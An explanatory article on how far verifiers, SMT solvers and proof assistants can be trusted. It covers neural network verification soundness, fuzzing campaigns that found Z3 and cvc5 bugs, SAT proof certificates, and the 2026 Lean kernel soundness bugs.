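# Trust in Open-Source Verification and Evaluation Tools for AI Safety

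## What verification tools promise and how they fail

Verification tools are programs that try to prove that other software meets its requirements on every input. Engineers use them on aircraft controllers and cryptographic code, and researchers have extended them to neural networks. Evaluation tools only run an AI model on a set of test tasks and score its answers. Much of this software is open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and reuse its code. People cite the output of these tools when they argue that a system is safe. But the tools are large programs with bugs of their own, and some bugs can make a verification tool accept a false statement as proved or an evaluation tool give a wrong answer a good score.

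### Tests, proofs and counterexamples

The oldest benchmark in neural network verification, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft, and picks one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives one of the engineers' requirements: if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A tester would run the network on many such encounters and look for a bad advisory, but there would always be encounters in between that she did not try. A neural network verifier analyzes the whole region of encounters at once, and when it succeeds, the requirement holds at every point.

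A property generally has a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. It holds if the network's output satisfies Q for every input that satisfies P. Verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. The verdict SAT ("satisfiable") means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT means that none does, so the property holds. A verifier may also return "unknown" or run out of time. The terms SAT and UNSAT come from SAT and SMT solvers. An SMT solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, decides whether a logical formula about numbers, strings or arrays has a solution.

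A verifier is sound if every property it declares proven is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns UNSAT, meaning "proven", is complete. Methods that translate the whole network into a formula for a solver are sound and complete in theory, but they cannot handle large networks, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). Faster approximate methods are usually sound but incomplete.

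Some tools give up soundness instead. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and then searches around the most extreme outputs for a violation. If it finds none, it can return UNSAT, which normally means that a verifier has proved there is no violation. Its developer openly describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", but a user who saw only the word UNSAT could not tell that the result came from testing.

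### Why one verdict is easier to check than the other

A SAT verdict normally comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that input, without knowing how the verifier found it. An UNSAT verdict covers infinitely many inputs, so it can't be confirmed by running the network. Unless the tool also writes out its reasoning as a proof certificate that a second program can check, the user has to trust the verdict.

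The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict to be correct. For a counterexample, this is fairly small, consisting of the specification and the software and hardware that run the network. The trusted base for an UNSAT result without a proof includes the entire verifier.

In the 2026 competition, for example, any tool that returned SAT had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers reran. They counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples against a new tool, Agate. Its developer, David Shriver, blamed this partly on a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples, which he has since fixed. The organisers' checks catch this kind of bug immediately, but one that made a tool wrongly return UNSAT could go unnoticed until somebody found a counterexample by other means.

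### How a verifier computes, and how one slip breaks it

Most leading neural network verifiers rely on bound propagation. The verifier starts from the permitted range of each input and works through the network layer by layer, computing for each neuron a range that contains every value the neuron can take. If the output range lies within the values the property allows, the property holds. The simplest version stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron as plain numbers. Stronger versions use linear functions of the inputs as bounds, which preserves some information about how neurons depend on each other. The computed ranges may be wider than the true ones, so the verifier can fail to prove a property that holds. It cannot prove a false property as long as every computed range contains all the values its neuron can take.

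A network with two neurons can show this. Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x), where x lies in [0, 2]. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so the first term lies in [0, 2]. Since 1 − x lies in [−1, 1], the second term lies in [0, 1]. A verifier that subtracts ranges correctly gets the lower bound on y by subtracting the largest second term from the smallest first term, 0 − 1 = −1. It gets the upper bound by subtracting the smallest second term from the largest first term, 2 − 0 = 2. So y lies in [−1, 2].

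Now suppose a programmer instead subtracts lower bound from lower bound and upper bound from upper bound. The program computes 0 − 0 = 0 and 2 − 1 = 1, and gives y the range [0, 1]. It then returns UNSAT for the query y < 0, which amounts to a proof that y is at least 0. The proof is wrong, because at x = 0, y is ReLU(0) − ReLU(1) = −1.

Nothing in the output would alert a user to the error. The faulty rule gives the right answer whenever the second range is a single number, so a developer who tested it by subtracting constants would see no problem. The faulty range is also never wider than the correct one, so the broken verifier looks better than a sound one because it appears to prove more properties with less work. In this toy case, random testing would expose the error quickly because y is negative for a quarter of the permitted inputs. In a network with thousands of inputs, the violations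 may occupy a region too small for random testing to find.

Branch and bound deals with ranges that are sound but too wide to prove a property. Take the sum of the same two terms, z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), which is never below 1. Simple ranges give [0, 3] because they ignore the fact that the two terms are never both 0, so the verifier cannot prove that z is at least 1. It can prove this by splitting the problem at x = 1, where the input to the second ReLU changes sign. Below that point z is x + (1 − x) = 1, and above it z is x, so the property holds in both halves. In general, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, the verifier splits the input region, or a neuron whose input can take either sign, until it has certified every piece or found a counterexample in one. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, which is why verifiers run out of time. Splitting also adds a source of error,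 since an UNSAT verdict can be false if the verifier misses even one piece.

### Where errors enter

The subtraction slip is a fault in code, but a false verdict can originate in at least seven places.

- The algorithm may be wrong before anyone implements it. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a method that checks a verifier's bounding rules for all networks within set size limits. It passes the question to an SMT solver, whose own bugs then matter.
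- The code may depart from a correct algorithm. Elsaleh and Katz (2023), in *DelBugV*, built a debugging aid and tried it on four verifiers that had produced incorrect results at the 2021 competition.
- The arithmetic may differ. Many proofs concern exact real numbers, while computers round, so a property can hold on paper and fail on the machine.
- An external solver may err. Many verifiers pass subproblems to a separate optimisation program, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that such solvers may use heuristics that break soundness.
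- The parser, which reads the input files, may misread the question. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard language for properties, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted subtly different files. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.
- The specification may not express what its author meant. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in VNN-LIB 1.0 users had to negate their requirement by hand, and that one line of mathematics could become a couple of thousand lines of specification.
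- Build and runtime settings may change the program that actually runs. Some frameworks merge layers for speed or choose between algorithms automatically, so the deployed network need not perform the same operations as the verified one.

Proving one component correct shrinks this list only a little. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes a formal proof about the core of the verifier VERAPAK, but that core relies on external verifiers, which need their own correctness guarantees.

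### What open source adds

Publishing the code helps with most of these problems, because outsiders can read the bounding rules, rebuild the program and run it on cases its developers never considered. But an open-source licence does not show that anyone has inspected the code.

The 2026 results give little reason to treat open code as a sign of correctness. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, both of which have public code, and none for PyRAT, which is closed-source. PyRAT's zero does not show that closed code is safer, because a false UNSAT is generally counted only if someone produces a valid counterexample.

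Vibecheck placed second, also with no recorded errors. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The team calls it "vibe-coded", a term for letting an AI write software without reviewing every line. The code is public, but users should probably not assume that its developers have read all of it.

Open code can also depend on closed components. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needs the commercial solver Gurobi for certain benchmarks, and two other entrants, CORA and NNV, require MATLAB. Users therefore cannot inspect all the code they must trust when they rely on these tools.

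### How large a network these tools can handle

Even a flawless verifier is useful only for networks it can handle. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that define a network, normally learned in training) to 138 million. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The 138-million-parameter image classifier came with only 18 problems, some of which let only one pixel vary. Much smaller networks can be hard to verify. When Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, it left about 5% unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, and over 14% for the worst model.

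Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark used models of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its proposers had deliberately made shallow and narrow. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) attributes the difficulty to softmax attention, the step that links every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other. Verifiers lose precision when they approximate this step.

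Critics therefore often object that, whatever these tools can do for small networks, they can't handle the AI systems people worry about most. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used testing library, argued that even a model with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. The speaker added that a proof of safety needs an accurate model of the world, so demanding a proof moves the problem without solving it.

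The number of possible texts supports the objection, at least for tools that can only query a model from outside. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, and that a sound black-box verifier may have to try them all. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. Bound propagation avoids this particular limit because it uses the network's internal weights and covers whole regions of inputs at once.

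Certification has not got very far with language models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to certify that the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 would keep predicting the same next token under small changes to the numerical representation of its input. They succeeded for 45 of 50 samples when comparing the prediction with only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when comparing it with the full vocabulary. The changes were at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the certified region contained no other actual text. The method also relies on a sampled estimate of its approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor, so the certificates are not proofs under the strict definition of soundness. The team's attacks found no counterexample, but that is only evidence from testing.

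Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify single components rather than full models, including some from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They plan to verify each block separately, then show that each block's possible outputs fall within the next block's verified inputs. For the GPT-2 layer they examined most closely, the verified set was still about five times too small.

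The objection is right about whole language models as of late 2026, but it has less force against small networks with narrow tasks, including some that could work alongside a language model. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, contains classifiers of about 4,000 parameters that detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The safeNLP proposal suggests using verified classifiers of this kind as filters for larger systems. The proof would cover only the filter, because a separate, unverified language model turns each sentence into the numbers that the filter takes as input.

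## Random testing of the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5

A bug in an SMT solver can affect every tool that relies on the solver. Program verifiers such as Dafny turn the question of whether a program can go wrong into logical formulas for the solver to decide. Amazon Web Services uses SMT solvers in Zelkova to check access policies for its cloud, and Microsoft uses them in SecGuru to check network policies. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) lists these uses along with neural network verification. Users of such tools usually hope the solver answers UNSAT, which means that no input leads to the error or that no outsider gets access.

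The two most widely used solvers are Z3, from Microsoft, and cvc5, the successor of CVC4. Each has more than half a million lines of code, mostly in C++. According to Winterer, there was little reason to doubt them in early 2019, because developers had worked on both for over a decade and very few wrong verdicts were known. He and his colleagues at ETH Zurich then began to fuzz the solvers, running them on large numbers of automatically generated formulas. Between July 2019 and July 2024, the team reported 1,825 bugs in the two solvers, including 483 soundness bugs, in which the solver gave the wrong verdict. Developers fixed 1,333 of the reported bugs.

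### How a fuzzer knows the right answer

A fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but a wrong verdict is harder to spot because nobody knows in advance whether a random formula has a solution, which is the very question the solver is being tested on.

In differential testing, a tester gives the same formula to two solvers. If one returns SAT and the other UNSAT, one of them is wrong, and substituting the proposed solution into the formula will often show which. This method misses any mistake that both solvers share. It also doesn't work for a feature that only one solver has, though a tester can sometimes compare two versions of that solver instead.

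The other way is to build formulas with a known answer. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) does this with a fuzzer called STORM, which takes an existing formula and assigns a value to each variable. Suppose the formula contains the conditions x > 3 and y = 2, and STORM assigns x = 1 and y = 2. The first condition is then false and the second is true. STORM combines such conditions using "and" and "not", and tracks whether each combination is true. It uses the true ones as they are and negates the false ones. The assigned values are therefore a solution to every formula it produces, so a solver that returns UNSAT must be wrong.

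STORM looks only for false UNSATs. Mansur and colleagues call these bugs "critical" because a verifier that relies on one can approve incorrect code. They tested seven solvers and found 29 such bugs: 23 in Z3, four in Yices2, two in MathSAT5 and none in CVC4. Six of the Z3 bugs were in new components that Z3's developers had asked the team to test, and another six were in an optional string solver.

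### Semantic fusion, step by step

Semantic fusion, which the ETH team also published in 2020, merges two formulas that are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable. For example, 0 < x < 5 and y < 0 are both satisfiable, since x = 1 satisfies the first and y = −1 the second.

1. The fuzzer joins the formulas with "and", which gives 0 < x, x < 5 and y < 0. This is still easy for a solver, because the part about x and the part about y have nothing to do with each other.
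2. It introduces a new variable z, which stands for x + y. It follows that x = z − y.
3. It replaces one occurrence of x, chosen at random, with z − y. The result is 0 < x, z − y < 5 and y < 0.

The old solution with z = 1 + (−1) = 0 satisfies the new formula, so UNSAT would be a bug. The solver has no information about how the fuzzer built the formula, and it must now handle a condition that links y and z.

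The fuzzer can also merge two unsatisfiable formulas, in which case SAT would be the wrong answer. It then has to include z = x + y as a condition, because otherwise the replacement could remove the contradiction. For example, replacing the second x in "x > 0 and x < 0" with z − y gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which has many solutions.

Winterer reports that semantic fusion found 39 soundness bugs. Most were in Z3, and most involved string handling or nonlinear arithmetic (where formulas multiply variables together). All of them were in the solvers' default arithmetic and string components, so users could encounter them without enabling any unusual options.

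STORM and semantic fusion can only make the changes that their rules allow. *DIVER*, by Kim, So and Oh, removes this restriction. Its fuzzer starts with a formula and one of its solutions, replaces a random part of the formula with almost any expression of the right type, and checks whether the solution still works. For example, x = 3 and y = 1 satisfy the formula "0 ≤ y and x = 2 + y". If DIVER replaces the first y with (y − 1)/x, that condition becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is still true, so DIVER keeps the new formula as a test. Most random changes would break the solution, so DIVER first calculates how much the value of each part could change without breaking it, and gives priority to the parts whose values can change the most.

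Since DIVER needs no second solver, it can test functions that only one solver offers. Seven of the 25 new bugs it found depended on such functions. Kim and colleagues gave the same starting formulas to five earlier fuzzers, which together found only seven of the 25. One bug DIVER found in cvc5's string solver was a mistake in the mathematics rather than the programming. The solver used a lemma that a developer said "is not valid", and the error had been there for two years.

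### Fuzzers that compare solvers

The ETH team's most productive fuzzer, OpFuzz, is also one of the simplest. It replaces an operator in a formula with another of the same type, such as "not equal" with "equal", and compares the solvers' answers. Winterer gives an example that starts from the true statement that for every integer a there is an integer b such that 2b ≠ a. OpFuzz changed ≠ to =, producing the false claim that every integer is even. CVC4 correctly returned UNSAT, but Z3 returned SAT.

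OpFuzz can replace each operator with only two or three others, and it can't make a formula longer or shorter. Its successor, TypeFuzz, generates new expressions. For example, it might replace a string variable with the number 0 converted to a string. TypeFuzz found 20 soundness bugs in CVC4's default mode alone. Seven of them had been in CVC4 for two years, and all the earlier fuzzing campaigns had missed them.

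Random testing can also miss very simple formulas, because nothing ensures that the fuzzer tries them. In *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, Winterer and Su (2024) therefore list formulas systematically. Their tool, ET, uses a grammar, which is a set of rules for writing valid formulas about, say, integers or arrays. It generates the smallest formulas first and continues up to a chosen number, such as a million. ET tried the formula "a = 0 and b = cos a", which has the obvious solution a = 0 and b = 1, but cvc5 returned UNSAT in its default mode. The bug dated back to CVC4 1.8, released in June 2020, and had survived several releases of cvc5.

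A person has to write ET's grammars, and write new ones when a solver gains new features. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) uses a language model to do this instead. Earlier researchers had asked language models to write test formulas directly, but about half the formulas were invalid, and every new test required another call to the model. In Once4All, GPT-4 reads the documentation for a theory, summarises it as a grammar, and then writes a Python program that generates pieces of formulas. The system tries 20 pieces and sends any error messages back to GPT-4 so that it can correct the program, for up to ten rounds. The program can then produce tests without further calls to the model.

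Once4All inserts these pieces into old formulas that once exposed bugs. For example, it might replace the two conditions in "T = 0 or T < 1" with a statement about the remainder of T divided by 3 and a statement about a string. Sun and colleagues adapted this example from a formula that crashed cvc5. The old formulas matter because their overall structure can determine which code the solver runs. One bug in cvc5 disappeared if the tester removed a "there exists" clause that barely affected the formula's meaning.

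Once4All ran about ten million tests. The team reported 45 bugs, of which developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Eleven of the bugs involved new theories or theories specific to one solver, which earlier fuzzers could not have tested.

| Fuzzer | How it judges the answer | Bugs | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | Known solution | 29 | 29 |
| Semantic fusion | Answer known by construction | 76 reported | 39 |
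| OpFuzz | Compares solvers | 1,254 reported | 312 |
| TypeFuzz | Compares solvers | 322 reported | At least 20 |
| DIVER | Known solution | 25 new | 12 |
| ET | Compares solvers | 84 confirmed | 13 |
| Once4All | Compares solvers or versions | 45 reported | 4 |

Most of the more than 1,500 reports from OpFuzz and TypeFuzz, like most of the bugs from ET and Once4All, were not wrong verdicts. Crashes made up 35 of Once4All's 45 bugs and 20 of ET's 84. A crash wastes the user's time but doesn't produce a false proof. Other bugs made the solver very slow, or made it give an invalid solution with a correct SAT verdict. Even the soundness figures overstate the number of false proofs, because for the tools that compare solvers they include false SATs, such as Z3's verdict on even numbers.

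### A false UNSAT in the verification of zero-knowledge programs

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug found during work on an actual verifier. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Some cryptocurrency systems use these proofs to protect hundreds of millions of dollars, and others use them to check people's identities privately. The programs behind the proofs translate into equations over a finite field, which here means whole numbers that wrap around at a 77-digit prime.

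A verifier can check such a program by using cvc5 to search for a solution to the equations that violates the desired property. Suppose the program has a variable b that should always be 0 or 1, and enforces this with the equation b(b − 1) = 0. The verifier adds the conditions b ≠ 0 and b ≠ 1. No value of b satisfies all three constraints, so cvc5 should return UNSAT.

Zero-knowledge programs often split numbers into bits, and cvc5 has a "split" solver for the resulting equations. It looks for sums of the form b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + …. If it derives that such a sum of n terms equals a constant of 2ⁿ or more, it returns UNSAT. This is correct when every variable in the sum is a bit. With two bits, for example, the sum is at most 1 + 2 = 3, so it cannot equal 4.

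The solver applied this rule without checking that the variables were bits. TBTL reduced the problem to a single equation, 2w₀ + w₁ = 4, in which both variables could be any number in the field. One solution is w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0. The solver treated the left side as a sum of two bits and returned UNSAT because 4 is at least 2².

The code already checked that every variable was a bit, but the check came a few lines later and applied only to a different step. The fix moved six lines so that the check came first. Alex Ozdemir, who had helped create the split solver, reviewed the change, and it went into cvc5 on February 27, 2026.

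A single equation of this kind could make cvc5 return UNSAT for a whole program, whether or not the property was true. TBTL noticed the bug while testing its own verifier, NAVe, on a collection of programs. The open-source version of another verifier, Picus, uses the same split solver. TBTL does not report that anyone deployed a flawed program because of the bug.

The formula is so short that systematic enumeration would probably have found it if anyone had written a grammar for finite fields. None of ET's eight grammars covered finite fields. Once4All tested them in 2025 and missed the faulty check in the split solver, but it found another mistake in how cvc5 handled sums of bits, which led to invalid solutions.

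### Whether the bugs matter to real users

Fuzzers produce many formulas that no engineer would write, so the bugs they find might never affect anyone. Some of the data fits this concern. Only eight of the 25 bugs DIVER found appeared in the solvers' default modes, and the rest required at least one extra option. Winterer and Su write that more than two-thirds of the bugs found in recent fuzzing campaigns involved quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") or less standard features. A Yices2 developer told Mansur and colleagues that a bug STORM found was in code that "had probably not been exercised much".

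But the default modes accounted for 286 of the 483 soundness bugs that Winterer counts, or 59%. Some of these bugs may not have threatened ordinary users, because an unusual formula can trigger a bug in the default mode. Other formulas were ordinary, as the cosine example shows. STORM's tests also keep the basic conditions of the formulas they start from, many of which come from solver competitions. When the team reported a bug STORM had found, a Z3 developer thought the formula came from a tool he had written for his PhD.

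Whether a feature is rare also depends on the user. Few cvc5 users need finite fields, but a verifier for zero-knowledge programs may need them in every query. NAVe relied on the part of cvc5 that contained the finite-field bug, even though the bug would look obscure in a list of fuzzing results.

Some bugs went unreported for years. This is reasonable evidence that users weren't running into them if the bugs caused crashes, but much weaker evidence if they produced false UNSATs, which look like successful proofs.

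Mansur and colleagues found 21 false UNSATs that other people had reported in CVC4, Yices2 and Z3 between November 2019 and February 2020 and that developers had fixed. The ETH team was already fuzzing Z3 and CVC4 then, so many of these reports may have come from fuzzing rather than from users trying to verify a program.

The finite-field case is therefore the clearest evidence that real verification work was affected. In testing, a working verifier received a false UNSAT on a program of the kind it was built to check. The fuzzing campaigns can't show how many past proofs were wrong, because they tested the solvers rather than the projects that depend on them. One way to find out would be to rerun old verification queries on the repaired solvers and see which verdicts change. In the meantime, users can request a proof certificate where the solver offers one.

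### What falling bug counts show

Winterer and Su used ET to test whether the solvers had become more reliable. They ran 61 releases of Z3, CVC4 and cvc5, dating from November 2016 to March 2024, on the same eight million formulas. Z3 4.5.0, the oldest Z3 release tested, gave the wrong verdict on about 6,600 formulas, and CVC4 1.5 on about 46,500. The newest release of each solver gave no wrong verdicts. String solving, long among the least stable areas, had shown no problems for many releases.

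This is good evidence that the solvers have improved on small, standard formulas. But ET's formulas in this experiment had at most two variables and no quantifiers. Developers had also already fixed bugs that ET had found, which gave later releases an advantage on this test. The comparison checked each solver's answers against the newest version of the other, so it could have missed mistakes that both made.

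The number of failing formulas is also a poor measure of the number of bugs, since one bug can affect thousands of formulas. Between cvc5 1.0.5 and 1.0.6, for example, the number of formulas with invalid solutions rose from 24 to 13,598, but a single new bug could have caused the whole increase.

When a fuzzer stops finding bugs in a solver, the solver may still have bugs of kinds that the fuzzer can't find. In 2009 an early fuzzer, FuzzSMT, found 16 defects in five other solvers and none in Z3. About ten years later, STORM and semantic fusion found dozens of soundness bugs in Z3. In a smaller example from 2025, Sun and colleagues ran Once4All and six earlier fuzzers on recent releases of Z3 and cvc5 for 24 hours each. The earlier fuzzers each found at most three bugs, and Once4All found more than any of them. Every fuzzer ran less than half of the lines of code in each solver, partly because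 the default settings leave many features switched off.

Developers also keep introducing new bugs as they add code. Most of the bugs that Once4All found existed only in development versions. One developer admitted, in reply to a report, that the bug came from their latest patch. But three of the Z3 bugs had been there for more than six years.

This is a reason to run fuzzers continuously instead of in occasional campaigns. CAST, a service presented in June 2026, tests Z3 and cvc5 automatically as their code changes. In a 90-day trial it found 42 bugs, 12 of them soundness bugs (wrong verdicts), and developers confirmed and fixed 33 of the 42. CAST found soundness bugs at about half the rate of the ETH campaign, which averaged about 24 per 90 days over five years. The comparison is rough because the ETH team used several fuzzers and the results depend on how much computing time each project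 used. Still, 12 soundness bugs in three months is a lot for two solvers that researchers had already been fuzzing for seven years.

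## Proofs that a second program can check: SAT solvers, SMT solvers and proof assistants

Fuzzing cannot show that a solver is free of bugs, but users can avoid trusting most of the solver's code if it produces a proof certificate and a much smaller program, the proof checker, checks every step. If a bug makes the solver wrongly report that a formula is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), its proof must contain an invalid step, and a correct checker will reject the proof.

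### What a certificate contains

SAT solvers handle the simplest kind of formula, in which every variable is either true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the barrier at a railway crossing is always down when a train is near. She describes the controller in two clauses and adds two more for the failure she wants to rule out:

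1. No train is near, or the sensor is on.
2. The sensor is off, or the barrier is down.
3. A train is near.
4. The barrier is up.

The solver should return UNSAT. It can justify this by resolution, a rule that takes two clauses that disagree about one variable, removes that variable and joins whatever is left. Clauses 1 and 3 disagree about the train, so resolution leaves only the statement about the sensor. Two more steps finish the proof:

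5. The sensor is on (from 1 and 3).
6. The barrier is down (from 2 and 5).
7. The empty clause (from 4 and 6).

The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. Because it follows from clauses 1 to 4, those clauses must contradict each other. Lines 5 to 7 are the certificate. At each step, a checker looks up two earlier lines and confirms that the new line follows from them. It doesn't repeat the solver's search, which may have taken hours on a hard problem.

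### How the SAT Competition came to require proofs

The 2011 SAT Competition, a contest for these solvers, had a separate track for certified UNSAT answers. Full resolution proofs never became popular there because, according to a later edition of the competition's *Certified UNSAT* page, participants found them too complicated to produce and too large to store.

By 2013 all participants in the certified tracks had chosen formats based on reverse unit propagation (RUP), in which the solver writes down each new clause but not how it was derived. The checker assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For example, to confirm "the sensor is on", it assumes that the sensor is off. Clause 1 then forces "no train is near", which contradicts clause 3. In an example this small, the solver could write down the empty clause alone, because the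 forced consequences of the original four clauses already contradict each other.

The next year the organisers accepted only the DRAT format, which according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) stands for Delete Resolution Asymmetric Tautologies. A DRAT file also records which clauses the solver has deleted, so the checker can drop them too and has less to search through. Unlike RUP, DRAT lets the solver add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, as long as the addition cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. For instance, the solver can introduce a new variable as an abbreviation.

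The LRAT format adds the missing sources. Each line lists the earlier clauses the checker needs, like "from 1 and 3" above, so the checker doesn't have to search for them and can be simple enough for researchers to prove it correct. Typically the solver writes a DRAT file, an ordinary program works out the sources and converts the file to LRAT, and a formally verified checker checks the result. Nobody has to trust the converter, because the checker would reject a bad conversion. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) accepts three families of proofs and offers a verified checker for each, including cake_lpr for LRAT.

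The SAT Competition has required proofs in its main track since 2016, according to Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues. Under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, the organisers disqualify any solver that gives a wrong answer or a wrong certificate. They can now detect a false UNSAT answer by checking its proof, even if nobody has found a solution.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size. In 2014, a few SAT Competition runs produced proofs of over 100 GB, the limit for local storage, and the organisers responded with a binary version of the DRAT proof format (SAT Competition, 2020). The largest proofs are now approaching a terabyte, according to *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026). In the worst case, proof size grows exponentially with the size of the formula unless NP equals coNP, which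 most complexity theorists doubt.

This is awkward for someone who rents a powerful server to solve a formula and then has to check the certificate on a laptop. Czerner and colleagues study an alternative called an interactive proof, in which the user's machine sends the server a series of random questions. If the server's verdict were false, its answers would almost certainly be inconsistent. Consistent answers would therefore give the user strong statistical evidence for the verdict, but no file that other people could recheck later.

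### Why SMT proofs are harder

An SMT solver also has to justify steps about numbers, strings and arrays. Suppose a formula requires x > 3, y > 0 and x + y < 2. A SAT solver would treat these as three unrelated statements. The arithmetic part of an SMT solver detects that they cannot all hold, and the proof has to show that adding the first two gives x + y > 3, which contradicts the third. A checker can easily add inequalities, but that rule doesn't apply to strings, so each theory needs its own rules.

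Simplification causes more trouble because a complete proof has to justify every rewrite rule that the solver used. Solvers constantly rewrite formulas into easier ones, for example by replacing x + 0 with x. They use hundreds of such rules, many of which developers added for speed and never documented.

Z3 has been able to write proofs for many years, but they contain steps labelled only "rewrite", which state that two expressions are equal and leave the checker to work out why. cvc5 can write more detailed proofs, either in the Alethe format, which a separate program called Carcara checks, or in another format for the checker Ethos. An Alethe proof can contain a gap where the solver has no rule to justify a step. Carcara then reports the proof as "holey" instead of valid, so users need to read the report and not just look for an error message.

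A detailed proof would probably have exposed the finite-field bug in cvc5, where the solver treated 2w₀ + w₁ = 4 as a sum of two bits. A sensible proof rule for such sums would require earlier lines showing that w₀ and w₁ are bits, and the solver had no such lines. A proof check might have missed the invalid string lemma that the fuzzer DIVER found, because the developers believed the lemma and might have written it into the checker's rules as well.

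SMT solvers don't yet face the same pressure as SAT solvers to produce proofs. Their annual contest, SMT-COMP (2026), announced five tracks for this year, and none is a proof track. The Model-Validation Track deals with the solutions that support "satisfiable" answers. In the Unsat-Core Track, a solver picks out a subset of the conditions that is already contradictory, which helps a user find the problem but doesn't prove the contradiction. Fazekas and colleagues call SMT proofs "a highly sought feature" and say that work to match the reliability of SAT solving is ongoing.

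### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Lean, Rocq (called Coq until recently) and Isabelle are among the best known. Most of a proof assistant helps people write proofs, and its automation can use SMT solvers or AI models. A small part called the kernel makes the final check of whether a proof is valid. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration in Lean, calls the kernel the smallest and most trusted piece of the system. A soundness bug in the kernel lets someone prove the proposition False, from which every other statement follows.

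Much more depends on Lean's kernel now than a year ago, because AI systems write proofs that nobody could read in full. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20 is 17 million lines long, compared with about 2.5 million for Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library.

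### The kernel bugs of 2026

People had found very few soundness bugs in Lean before 2026. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that this changed because AI models became very good at finding them. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, someone had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept bad proofs.

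A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug on July 28. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

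*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains the mistake. Lean users can define nested data types, such as a tree in which each node contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler auxiliary type. If the definition had a parameter that none of its fields used, the parameter disappeared in the translation, and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put a meaningless expression in that parameter and use it to derive False. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would have caught the bad expression, but the attacker could send the definition straight to the kernel.

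Lean users who distrust the kernel can export a proof and run it through a different checker. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. It didn't share the kernel's bug, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz file because of an unrelated bug. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where the official kernel failed to inspect. Someone had already reported the nanoda bug, and its developers had fixed it a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Another checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied the kernel's method for nested types.

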